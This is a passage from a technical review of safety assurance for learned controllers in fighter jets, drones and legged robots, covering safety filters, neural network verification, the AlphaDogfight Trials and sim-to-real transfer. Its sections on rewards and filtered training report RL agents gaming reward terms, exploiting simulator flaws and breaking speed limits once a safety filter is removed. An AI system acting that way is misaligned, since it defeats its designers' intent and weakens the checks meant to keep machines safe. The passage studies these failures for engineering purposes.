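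In a filter based on a quadratic programme, conflicting limits can leave no solution. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for a simulated satellite that had to point its antenna, protect its sensor, charge its battery and control its temperature. It adds slack variables, which let the filter break a limit in return for a very large penalty, for example 10¹², in the sum that the filter minimises. The filter then breaks low-priority limits only when it has no alternative. This is a sensible way to rank a satellite's battery below its structure, but it makes some of the hard constraints soft.

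### Over-caution and oscillation

Engineers can protect a proof against most of these errors by adding margin, but this usually makes the filter intervene too early. Singletary and colleagues found that their filter activated relatively far from the altitude floor. Part of the cause is the choice of backup. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) explains that an overly cautious backup manoeuvre or a small backup set makes the whole filter conservative, and proposes a method for computing a larger backup set together with a controller that can keep the system inside it.

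A correct switching rule can also be needlessly strict. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the policy briefly enters a state from which the backup could not recover, then returns safely by itself. A rule that allows only recoverable states would never let this policy act. In most of their simulations, the learned monitor left the policy in control for much longer than the look-ahead methods did, often by over 50 per cent. Too much caution can itself be dangerous in combat, since a jet that cannot fly low may be easier to detect. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues say that a good design needs to avoid nuisance interventions and give people a way to turn the system off.

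The machine can also oscillate near a limit. In a switching design, if the policy keeps pushing towards a boundary, the backup takes over and moves the machine away, but the policy then regains control and pushes towards the boundary again. According to Wang and colleagues, switching is in principle the least restrictive design, but it can produce rapid chatter and erratic motion, whereas barrier filters correct the command more smoothly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) instead cites chatter in safety filters as a reason to return to Simplex on machines with little computing power. Both can be right, because a filter that is smooth in theory may still chatter when its measurements are noisy.

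Blending reduces the problem but does not remove it. When the pilot of the X-62A pushed against an altitude limit, λ rose and fell and the aircraft bobbed gently. Singletary and colleagues could have damped this motion by giving the backup more control near the limit, but they chose to preserve the pilot's authority.

*The Space-Time Transform* (2026) explains that a standard barrier filter has no memory, so it reacts at once to every jump in its measurements, including those caused by noise. Engineers often smooth the measurements first, which steadies the commands but delays the readings. If a jet is descending at 125 metres per second, a delay of a tenth of a second in the altitude reading makes it appear 12.5 metres higher than it is.

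## Proofs about the neural network itself

In neural network verification, researchers prove facts about the trained network itself, which the proofs in the previous section treat as a black box. They choose a region of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, then try to show that every input in the region gives an acceptable output. For a jet, the claim might be that the network never commands more than 4 g at any speed between 150 and 300 metres per second and any dive angle up to 30 degrees. Testing cannot prove such a claim, because the region contains infinitely many inputs. A verification tool searches the region for a counterexample, an input that gives an unacceptable output. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

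### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of this work concerns networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explain their method on a network with one input x, two such neurons and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The output y is the absolute value of x. Suppose that x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and that the claim to be proved is that y never exceeds 1.5. The true maximum of y is 1, so the claim is correct.

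The way to prove it with the least computation is to carry a range through the network layer by layer. As x runs from −1 to 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is valid but too loose to prove the claim, because the calculation treats the two neurons as independent. In fact, y could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once. The looseness can grow with depth. If each further stage subtracts the midpoint of the true range and takes the absolute value again, the true range halves every time while the calculated range stays at 2. After six stages, counting the first, the bound is 64 times too wide.

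Better methods bound each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds the two lines, x cancels and y is at most 1, which proves the claim. But each line lies above the corner in its neuron's response, so at x = 0 the bound still allows an output of 1 when the true output is 0. In a large network these gaps add up, and the bound may again be too loose.

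An exact method then has to split the problem into cases. If x is zero or more, h₂ is off and y = x. If x is negative, h₁ is off and y = −x. Within each case the network is a single linear formula, which standard software can check quickly. But the number of cases can double with every neuron. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network.

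### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues applied their method, Reluplex, to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers had first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified avionics. They later trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in under three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right.

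Reluplex avoids most of the splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, by temporarily allowing a neuron's output to be wrong for its input and then repairing the mismatch. It splits a neuron into on and off cases only after repairing it five times. For every property in these experiments, the deepest nesting of splits, averaged over the networks tested, was at most 69 out of a possible 300. The table gives some of the results.

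| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | All proved | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
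| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | Not given |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

Larger input regions take longer to verify. In a separate test, Katz and colleagues checked whether small changes to the inputs could alter the advice. For one starting point, a proof covering changes of up to 0.01 in each input took six seconds, while one covering changes of up to 0.1 took about four hours.

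A property can also fail because it was specified wrongly. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder was far away and slow. It failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice.

These proofs cover only the advice. They do not show that an aircraft following it would avoid a collision, because that also depends on how the aircraft moves and what the networks output a second later.

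### The tools in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare verification tools at an annual contest, VNN-COMP. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. Three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, finding that 139 properties held and 47 failed. The problems include the strong-turn property on which Reluplex had timed out. Some of the improvement comes from graphics processors, and some from the straight-line bounds described above, which the best tools combine with splitting.

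The largest network in the 2026 contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, though, because some of the questions about that classifier involve changing only one pixel. The organisers selected 60 problems about much smaller classifiers, many for their difficulty, and the best tool settled 38 of them. Control policies are small by these standards. The robot-dog network described earlier has 896 hidden neurons, so its size alone would not rule out a proof.

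Verification tools also contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from the contest's fourth-placed tool and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN. They recorded none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Rounding can also cause errors, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic while the aircraft's computer rounds every number. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex also rounds, so its answers are not absolutely guaranteed. The contest's organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that can be checked independently.

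### Analysing the network and the vehicle together

A safety claim about motion has to cover the whole control loop. Closed-loop tools start with a set of possible states, bound the commands the network could give in any of those states, and calculate where the vehicle could be one control step later. They then repeat this from the new set.

The bounds can get looser at every step. Suppose a drone's height error is x metres, and every tenth of a second the policy commands a vertical speed of −x metres per second. Each step then reduces the error by a tenth. A tool that bounds the error and the command separately ignores the relationship between them, so it has to allow for a command in the wrong direction. If the error starts at up to 1 metre, the tool's bound after one step is 1.1 metres. After 50 steps, its bound is 117 metres, while the true error is at most about 5 millimetres. Practical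 tools keep track of how the command depends on the state, or divide the starting set into pieces and analyse each one separately.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four such tools and 12 test problems. The controllers had at most 1,000 neurons, and the successful proofs covered between 1 and 20 seconds of motion. In one problem, a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables had to reach a target height and stay near it for the rest of a five-second run. It started level, with each position coordinate within 0.4 metres of zero and each velocity within 0.4 metres per second of zero. CORA proved in 33 seconds that the quadrotor would do this from any such start. CROWN-Reach divided the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers made the starting ranges 100 times narrower. None of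 the tools solved a spacecraft-docking problem, although the controller appeared to work in simulation.

The competition offers no closed-loop proof for a network flying a realistic fighter. None of its 12 problems involves an F-16. The closest is an "airplane" with a mass of 1, gravity of 1 and no aerodynamics beyond the forces its controller commands. Three tools proved that this controller fails, and JuliaReach found a violation within 0.7 seconds of flight.

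Another problem combines a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots on climbing and descending with a model of how the aircraft moves in response. An aircraft is descending towards an intruder 129 to 133 feet below, and must stay more than 100 feet from it vertically for ten seconds. At an initial descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, the tools proved that the advice keeps the aircraft far enough away. At 22.5, the advice worked if the pilot responded with average acceleration, but not if the pilot chose the worst response that still complied. At 25.5, it failed with both responses.

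The benchmark's equations show that the network did not cause the failure at 25.5 feet per second. The benchmark limits upward acceleration to a third of g. From 129 feet, even immediate acceleration at that limit leaves only 99.5 feet of separation after two seconds. The aircraft had started outside its safe set, so no advice could have satisfied the requirement.

### Networks that are easier to prove safe

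Engineers can limit how fast a network's output changes. A network has a Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L × d. Suppose a policy's load-factor command has L = 2 g per unit of input, and no tested input produces more than 3.6 g. Every input within 0.2 units of a tested one then produces at most 4 g, so if the test grid is fine enough that every allowed input is that close to a tested one, the tests prove the 4 g limit for all of them. With 25 grid points per input, a network with five inputs needs about 10 million tests, which is feasible, but one with 12 inputs needs an infeasible 6 × 10¹⁶.

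Multiplying together the largest amplification in each layer gives an upper bound on L, which engineers can cap by scaling down the weights during training. The bound is often loose; for the two-neuron network above, it is 2, while the true constant is 1. A low cap also reduces performance, because it prevents the policy from reacting sharply when a small change in the situation calls for a very different command.

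Researchers at Caltech used such a cap in 2019 for a drone-landing controller called Neural Lander. Near the ground, a quadrotor's own downwash exerts a force on it that is hard to model. Neural Lander kept a conventional control law and added a network that predicted this force. The prediction and the rotor commands depended on each other, and the cap ensured that this circular calculation would converge. It also supported a proof that the tracking error shrinks to within a fixed bound. In 2022 the related Neural-Fly controller applied the approach to wind, adjusting its learned model during flight. In both cases, the size of the final error depends on how accurately the network predicts forces that were not in its training data, and the proof has to assume that accuracy.

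Training can also make a network easier to verify. Sasaki and colleagues compared two controllers of the same size that steered a simple robot around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of nearby states instead of single points.

A third approach is to train a certificate alongside the controller. The certificate is a second network that computes a number for each state, much like a control barrier function. Training aims to satisfy two conditions. Every state with an acceptable value must be within the machine's limits, and the controller must never move the machine from a state with an acceptable value to one with an unacceptable value. A verification tool then checks both conditions over the whole region, and any counterexample can be used in further training. If the check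 succeeds, the guarantee has no time limit, unlike a closed-loop proof that covers five seconds. The guarantee rests on this final check, so it holds however the engineers found the certificate.

The 2026 contest included 12 such certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all of them, proving six valid and six invalid. The set mixed unfinished certificates with fine-tuned ones, so half is not a typical failure rate, but the invalid ones show why the check is necessary. Another group of problems used a Lyapunov function, a certificate that works like stored energy. If its value always falls, the machine settles at its target. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, two tools settled all 80 problems, proving 68 and refuting 12. No other tool proved any.

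### What the proofs cannot cover

Camera images make proofs difficult because nobody can write down which arrays of pixels count as "a taxiway in light rain". One contest problem, based on a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, replaces the camera with a second network that generates images from four numbers. Nine tools settled all 60 questions about it, but their answers apply only to images that the generator can produce. Another benchmark instead uses images calculated from a detailed three-dimensional scan. It allows the camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than the vibration on a robot.

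Contact with the ground causes a different problem because the forces on a robot change abruptly when its foot lands, and the moment of landing depends on the height of ground that the robot may never have measured. A tool would need limits on the terrain's height, friction and stiffness, and would have to follow every possible order of footfalls. None of the 12 closed-loop problems involves a foot touching the ground.

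The vehicle model can also be wrong in ways that change the result. Three tools proved that a controller for a simple pendulum worked when it updated its command every 0.05 seconds. In a fourth, immrax, which modeled the command as changing continuously, the same controller failed. The quadrotor certificates have a similar weakness, because their proofs cover a small network that approximates the equations of flight rather than the equations themselves.

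A proof provides no information outside the verified region. The quadrotor result applies to a drone that starts level and nearly still, so it does not cover one that a gust has just tipped over. The 12 problems also include no opponents. The intruder in the collision-avoidance problem holds a constant course, and the only explicit disturbance, in a model of a small vehicle, is at most 0.0001. As with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a tool can include an enemy only within stated limits, and wider limits make the reachable set grow faster and the proof harder to complete.

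### Errors that partial proofs have found

Defenders of verification reply that a proof can be useful without covering everything. The "weak left" counterexample in ACAS Xu was a real error, an input for which the network disagreed with the table it was meant to reproduce. Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, but testing could not have proved that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" anywhere in a region where an intruder is directly ahead. An earlier certification effort simulated 1.5 million encounters, which still left gaps between the tested points.

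Engineers who retrain a network have to repeat every proof about it, which took days of computing in 2017. At 116 seconds per problem, all 186 ACAS Xu checks take at most six hours, so a team could run them overnight after each change.

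## Experiments in simulation

Researchers train learned controllers in simulation and run most of their tests there. They can crash a simulated jet many times at little cost and replay the same fight with one detail changed, but the results apply only to the simulated machine.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The best-known experiment of this kind is the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020, in which DARPA tested whether AI could learn close-range air combat. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran the contest, and *AlphaDogfight Trials*, by its staff (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), describes it in detail. The eight teams came from Aurora, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech.

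The simulator used JSBSim, an open-source flight dynamics model. DARPA (2019) first announced an F-15C as the simulated aircraft, but the teams flew an F-16. Each agent set the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle inputs to the aircraft's flight control system fifty times a second. It received data on its own position, motion, fuel and thrust, and on its opponent's position, velocity, attitude, rotation rates and remaining health. Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's agent, report that none of this data contained sensor noise.

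The gun fired no simulated bullets. While the opponent was inside the gun's cone, it lost health at a rate that depended only on the distance d in feet:

damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

In the first two events, the teams fought agents that the laboratory had written, which ranged from one that flew straight and level to one that had learned by playing against itself. The teams fought each other in May 2020 and again in the finals that August, where Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Heron's agent then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, who flew in a virtual reality headset. The agent won all five fights, the first four quickly as the aircraft met. In the fifth, the pilot survived the early passes by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight.

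Heron trained its agent by reinforcement learning alone. Its lead machine-learning engineer, Ben Bell, said the company used a "league" of 100 different agents and no hand-written expert system, according to Tech Monitor. The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight* adds that these agents had different goals and network designs. Variety matters because a policy that always meets the same opponent may learn a trick that beats only that opponent. To avoid this, the laboratory's own training system kept frozen copies of earlier agents and matched each new agent mostly against the stronger ones.

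A 5–0 score leaves considerable uncertainty about how often the agent would win. If the fights were independent, the score would rule out only a true win rate below about 55 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. All five fights were also against the same pilot. DIGIT reported that the pilot could change tactics during the match while the agent could not learn, which may be why the last fight went on longer. Lockheed Martin's runner-up agent also beat a weapons-course graduate 5–0, which strengthens the case for the agents' skill.

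### Why the agents attacked head-on

DeMay and colleagues attribute Heron's success to aggressive, accurate gun attacks from the front. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* described Heron's rounds against other programs as "playing chicken". Peacetime training rules limit pilots' use of such attacks because two jets flying toward each other can collide.

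The contest's rules did little to discourage head-on gun attacks. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, an attacker crosses the gun's whole range, from 3,000 feet to 500, in 1.4 seconds. It then has 0.28 seconds, time for 14 decisions, to avoid hitting the other aircraft. Pope and colleagues write that a fight ended when an aircraft ran out of health or went below the hard deck, or after 300 seconds, but they do not mention collisions.

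Lockheed Martin's agent learned this behaviour from its rewards. The agent consisted of three policies and a fourth network that chose between them ten times a second. Two of the policies, called "shooters", were rewarded for pointing at the opponent and having it in gun range, and penalised for being in the opponent's gun range and for flying too low. They got no reward for being behind the opponent, so they learned to attack from every direction, including head-on. The third policy was rewarded for staying behind the opponent's tail and penalised for getting too close during a chase.

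None of these formulas contained a term for load factor or airframe wear, but DIGIT reported that the winning algorithm had to stay within what a human could withstand in an F-16, including on g-forces. Both can be true if the simulated flight control system imposed the limit. The policy would then have learned to command as much load factor as the system allowed, and nothing in its training would have taught it to command less on an aircraft without that protection.

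Later projects put more of the rules into training as soft constraints, using penalties. The planned formation flight described earlier does this, and a 2025 project on team combat penalises agents for leaving the permitted area and for shooting down friendly aircraft.

Critics also object that the agents had perfect information, which DeMay and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. The laboratory tried to make the match fair by designing the pilot's display to give him the same information as the agent. But he had to read it from gauges and symbols while flying, whereas the agent received every number 50 times a second. Exact data is a large advantage when the gun's cone is only about 105 feet wide at a range of 3,000 feet and 17 feet wide at 500. The match tested flying and aiming, but not finding and tracking an opponent.

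### Rewards that teach the wrong behaviour

An agent can earn a high reward in a way its designers did not want. DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping makes this more likely, because each added term creates another way to score. They preferred curriculum learning, in which the agent starts with an easier version of the task and the game's own score remains the goal.

The clearest flight example is *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025), in which simulated fighter aircraft were meant to learn to escape. One reward gave an agent 0.1 points for every time step it spent more than 13 kilometres from its opponents, and took away 0.1 for every step within 6 kilometres. An agent lost 2 points if it was destroyed. Before discounting, an agent that kept its distance for 100 steps and was then destroyed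 would still finish with 8 points. The discount factor of 0.95 per step weakened the penalty further, so a loss 50 steps away counted as only 0.15 points.

A second version gave the bonus only to agents that were also flying faster than 600 knots. These agents left the permitted area more often, which counted as a loss. One of the two aircraft types had a top speed of exactly 600 knots, so it could never get the bonus. The agents survived longest when the reward had no bonuses, only penalties for being destroyed, hitting a friend or leaving the area.

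Penalties can also encourage the wrong behavior. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained agents to balance a pendulum and ended each run when it tipped too far. Their original reward formula gave zero or negative points at every step, so an agent could have lost fewer points by letting the pendulum fall at once. They added 5 points per step to make keeping it upright worthwhile.

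The same researchers trained agents to dock a simulated spacecraft under a speed limit that fell as the craft approached its target. One group got points for closing the distance and for docking, and lost a point for a crash, but was not penalised for speeding. In tests, these agents broke the limit on about half of their steps and docked in 47 per cent of runs. Agents that were also penalised for speeding averaged about one violation in a run of some 760 steps, and docked more often, in 68 per cent of runs.

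Sometimes designers have to choose between safety and winning. Selmonaj and colleagues' standard combat reward took 2 points from an agent that shot down a friendly aircraft. When they also took 2 points from the victim, friendly fire fell but more fights ended in a draw. They kept the original reward because accepting some risk of friendly fire gave better combat results. That choice is defensible in a study of simulated tactics, but an air force would need to make it openly, and it is easy to miss when it is just one number in a training script.

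### Policies that depend on the simulator's details

A policy can also exploit errors in the simulated physics, as the humanoid described earlier did when it glided instead of walking. The simulated gun in AlphaDogfight allowed similar exploitation, because it began doing damage as soon as the aircraft's nose pointed at the target. A real shell takes time to arrive, and a fast-moving target may have left its path by then.

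Lockheed Martin's team found that its agent sometimes won a simulated fight on one type of graphics processor and lost the identical fight on another. Given the same inputs, the network produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million between the two processors, probably because they rounded numbers differently. The agent made 50 decisions a second, and these differences built up until the two fights diverged.

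The team responded by cutting the policy's inputs to six decimal places and its commands to two, and training it with these coarser values. This removes most of the tiny differences but not all of them, because a command of 0.4999999 becomes 0.49 while one of 0.5000001 becomes 0.50. A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of software and hardware. Engineers who change an aircraft's processor would need to repeat at least some of the tests, even if the network's weights stay the same.

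### Training behind a safety filter

Run time assurance can protect a policy during training as well as in use, but a policy that has always had a filter to correct it may not learn to act safely by itself. Hamilton and colleagues tested this by training 880 agents, ten with different random seeds in each of 88 set-ups. The agents balanced the pendulum or docked the spacecraft in two or three dimensions, and none controlled an aircraft.

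Some agents trained without a filter, and some of these were penalized for breaking limits. Others trained with a filter under one of three conditions: the filter only corrected unsafe commands, the agent was also penalized whenever the filter intervened, or the filter's command replaced the agent's in the training data. The researchers then ran each trained agent 100 times, both with and without a filter.

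The table gives results for agents that learned with PPO, a common training algorithm, behind a Simplex-style filter that simulated its backup manoeuvre.

| Task | Penalty when the filter intervened | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
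| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the filter. Agents from the same set-up could differ depending on the random seed, so a team that trains one policy cannot assume it has avoided the problem. The dependence probably arises because, when a filter replaces a dangerous command with a safe one and nothing else changes, the training algorithm credits the good outcome to the dangerous command. A penalty for each intervention corrects this, but not reliably, as the two-dimensional results show.

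With PPO, recording the filter's command usually made things worse, even though the agent then learns from what actually happened. On the pendulum, agents trained this way lasted the full ten seconds with the filter and an average of about three seconds without it.

Agents can depend on a safety filter even when their success rate barely changes without it. With another filter, which used a formula for the safe set, agents trained without a penalty for interventions docked in 85 per cent of runs with the filter and 83 per cent without it. Without the filter, though, they broke the speed limits on about two thirds of their steps. Agents that had been penalized for interventions docked slightly more often and averaged about one violation per run.

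Across all the experiments, the most consistent method was to train without a filter and penalise violations. This is practical in simulation, where a violation harms nobody. If training must happen on a real machine, Hamilton and colleagues recommend a filter with a penalty for each intervention. They also found that some earlier studies had favoured filtered training by giving the filtered agents easier starting positions or better-tuned settings. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared when they made the comparisons fair.

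The results may not apply to a fighter, whose task is much harder and includes an opponent. But an aircraft's filter can fail, or a pilot can turn it off, and a policy that depends on it may then be at its most dangerous. Testing this on a real jet would be hard to justify, but a team can easily check for it by rerunning its simulations with the filter disabled and counting violations as well as successes.

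### Training data and combat sensors

The agents in most air-combat simulations receive a clean list of numbers about the enemy. Search, an Air Force test pilot, notes that this list may contain fewer than 100 values, while an aircraft's sensors can produce megabits of data every second. Someone has to decide how to reduce the sensor data to such a list, and errors can enter at that stage. For example, a radar's pulse pattern can make a target's range or speed ambiguous. The false warnings, lost infrared contacts and navigation drift described earlier can also cause errors.

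The drift alone would matter in a gunfight. An inertial navigation system that drifts by 0.8 nautical miles an hour is wrong by about 810 feet after ten minutes. If an agent received the opponent's position by radio as map coordinates and compared it with its own drifting position estimate, it could aim hundreds of feet to one side, far outside the AlphaDogfight gun's cone. An agent with a good radar could avoid this error by measuring the opponent's relative position directly, but it would depend on the radar.

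Search presents Tunnel, a simulator designed to let researchers change an agent's sensors and tasks quickly. It has fewer than 300 lines of Python and a non-linear model of the F-16. The aircraft must fly through a tunnel about 1.5 nautical miles long and four wingspans wide without touching the walls. The agent can receive distances to the walls in various directions, like the readings of a laser scanner, instead of exact positions.

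Reinforcement learning did badly on this apparently easy task. Agents given nine distance readings, including a short history of them, reached the end only some of the time, and adding the aircraft's own state made them less successful. A hand-written controller with one line of arithmetic for pitch and one for roll reached the end reliably, as did a network trained to imitate an existing autopilot. *Search* concludes that designers should choose the simplest method that works reliably.

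The experiment is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general, because one person did the whole study in about a week, while Lockheed Martin trained some of its AlphaDogfight policies for up to a month. But the experiment suggests that success with perfect data may not carry over to different inputs, even when the aircraft is the same and not under fire.

In a second version of Tunnel, the aircraft had no GPS and had to avoid enemy missile zones using an out-of-date map. An ordinary autopilot flew the planned route. When the aircraft's sensors failed to detect that a zone had changed, the autopilot followed the route into it. The autopilot controlled the aircraft's motion as designed, but a real aircraft might have been lost.

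### Teams of aircraft and longer ranges

Research has since moved from duels to teams, usually with a simpler model of flight. Selmonaj and colleagues simulated up to five aircraft on each side, with separate policies for fighting and escaping and a "commander" network that chose between them. The aircraft stayed at a constant altitude, and the simulator tracked only speed and direction. In fights of three against three, the best commander won 63.7 per cent, lost 16.2 per cent and drew the rest. Its opponents chose at random between fighting and escaping, so the result only compares the commander's choices with random ones.

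When the same kind of commander could observe three nearby opponents instead of two, its win rate fell to 48.2 per cent, perhaps because choosing among more options was harder to learn. In one set of tests, most of the remaining losses happened in head-on attacks, when two aircraft fired at the same time with equal chances of destroying each other.

These results are about tactics. They provide little evidence about whether a learned controller could fly the manoeuvres, because the model does not simulate loss of altitude or stalling. They also assume perfect information. That assumption is harder to justify in combat beyond visual range, where an aircraft knows its opponent only through long-range sensors. The BVR Sim experiment described earlier covered such ranges, but its win rates depended heavily on the inner loop.

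Results from different simulators are also hard to compare. A win rate depends on the opponents, the starting positions and the gun model, so 60 per cent in one simulator may represent more skill than 90 per cent in another. *ACE* (Greco, 2026), a master's thesis from Milan, proposes a common framework for simulated dogfights because the field is too fragmented for fair comparison.

### How many simulated runs are enough

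Comparisons within a single simulator are more reliable. If two policies fly the same fights against the same opponents, many of the simulator's errors affect both. The comparison can still mislead when one policy has learned to exploit an error and the other has not.

Simulation is also the only practical way to measure very rare failures. Search cites Air Force guidance that treats a risk as medium at one in 10,000 and negligible at one in 10 million. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that failures are rarer than one in 10 million takes about 30 million runs without a failure. At five minutes each, these runs would take 285 years of flying, but a thousand simulators running at ten times real speed would finish them in about ten days. Even with no failures, the 1,000 test fights that Selmonaj and colleagues used for each evaluation could show only that failures are rarer than about one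 in 330.

Engineers can also start runs in situations that rarely arise by chance. Lockheed Martin did this when training its shooter policies, placing them inside an opponent's gun range or the opponent inside theirs. A safety team could do the same with steep dives near the ground or near-collisions with a wingman, and collect thousands of examples in an afternoon.

But the count applies only to events that the simulator can produce. Thirty million fights in the AlphaDogfight simulator would include no radar dropouts, because its agents always knew exactly where the enemy was.

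## Hardware experiments with small drones and legged robots

Experiments on real machines reveal faults that a simulator leaves out. For a drone race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, a team from Delft University of Technology trained six neural networks, which each completed about 90 per cent of their simulated flights. In the race hall, some drones crashed because an accelerometer reached the top of its range or because interference corrupted the camera images. The training simulator gave the networks the drone's position and speed directly, so it could not produce either fault. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) found that simulation predicted the drones' race times well but their crash rates poorly.

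### How a walking policy reaches a real robot

Engineers typically train a walking policy in a simulator that runs thousands of copies of the robot at once. The policy controls every copy and learns from their combined experience. Engineers apply domain randomisation across the copies and make the ground rougher as the robots improve. In 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia used this method on ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. Training on a single graphics processor took under four minutes for flat ground and about twenty for uneven ground.

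The simulator also needs a realistic model of the motors. Standard equations describe rigid legs well, but the electronics and software inside a real actuator are much harder to model. For *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), researchers recorded the commands sent to ANYmal's actuators and the torques that resulted, then trained a network to predict the torques. They used this "actuator net" in the simulator at each of the robot's 12 joints. A policy trained there beat ANYmal's previous speed record by 25 per cent, and another got the robot up after a fall. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) reports a computing time of about 25 microseconds per action. An actuator net describes only motors like those measured, so wear or a replacement part can make it inaccurate.

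A simulator also contains facts that the robot cannot measure, such as the friction under each foot and the exact shape of the ground. Engineers exploit this by training two policies. A teacher receives this privileged information and learns by reinforcement learning, which is much easier with a full view of the terrain. A student, which receives only what the robot's own sensors provide, then learns to copy the teacher. Training adjusts the student to minimise

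E‖a_student(o₁, …, o_t) − a_teacher(s_t)‖²

where s_t is the true state of the simulated world at time t, o₁ to o_t are the sensor readings so far, and a is the resulting command. Only the student goes onto the robot.

The student can match the teacher only if its recent readings contain information about what it cannot measure directly. If a foot slides further than expected from the command, the ground is probably slippery. If a leg stops early, it has probably hit a step. Students therefore take a history of readings as input, or keep a memory from one decision to the next.

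Memory helps only after the robot has touched something, though, so a student without cameras can't tell that its next step will land on ice. Training on squared error also moves the student's command towards the average of the teacher's two commands when its readings fit two kinds of ground equally well. If the teacher would lift a foot 4 centimetres on flat ground and 20 on stairs, the student lifts it about 12, which is too low for a 17-centimetre step.

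Some projects give the privileged information to a critic instead of a teacher. The critic is a second network that estimates the reward still to come, and engineers discard it after training. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot's falling policy this way in *SafeFall*. The critic received the robot's true position and velocity, while the policy received only joint and inertial readings from the last five time steps, a tenth of a second in all.

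### ANYmal outdoors and underground

In 2020, the ETH Zurich group used teacher-student training to develop a controller that could walk ANYmal over rough ground. The student controller used no cameras and had trained only on rigid simulated terrain, yet it crossed mud, snow, rubble and running water. A version published in 2022 added a terrain map built from cameras or laser scanners, and a network with memory that learned how much weight to give the map. When snow or tall grass made the map inaccurate, the controller relied on measurements from the robot's legs. The robot completed a hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people.

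In September 2021 the group's team, CERBERUS, won the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, in which robots explored tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces. Its four ANYmals walked more than 1,700 metres without a fall. If falls happen at a constant average rate, that record shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the robots fall less than about once every 570 metres on such ground. The course had smoke, dust and rubble, but nobody was trying to knock the robots over. Researchers have since made similar policies fail by searching for the inputs they handle worst.

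### Counted trials with humanoids

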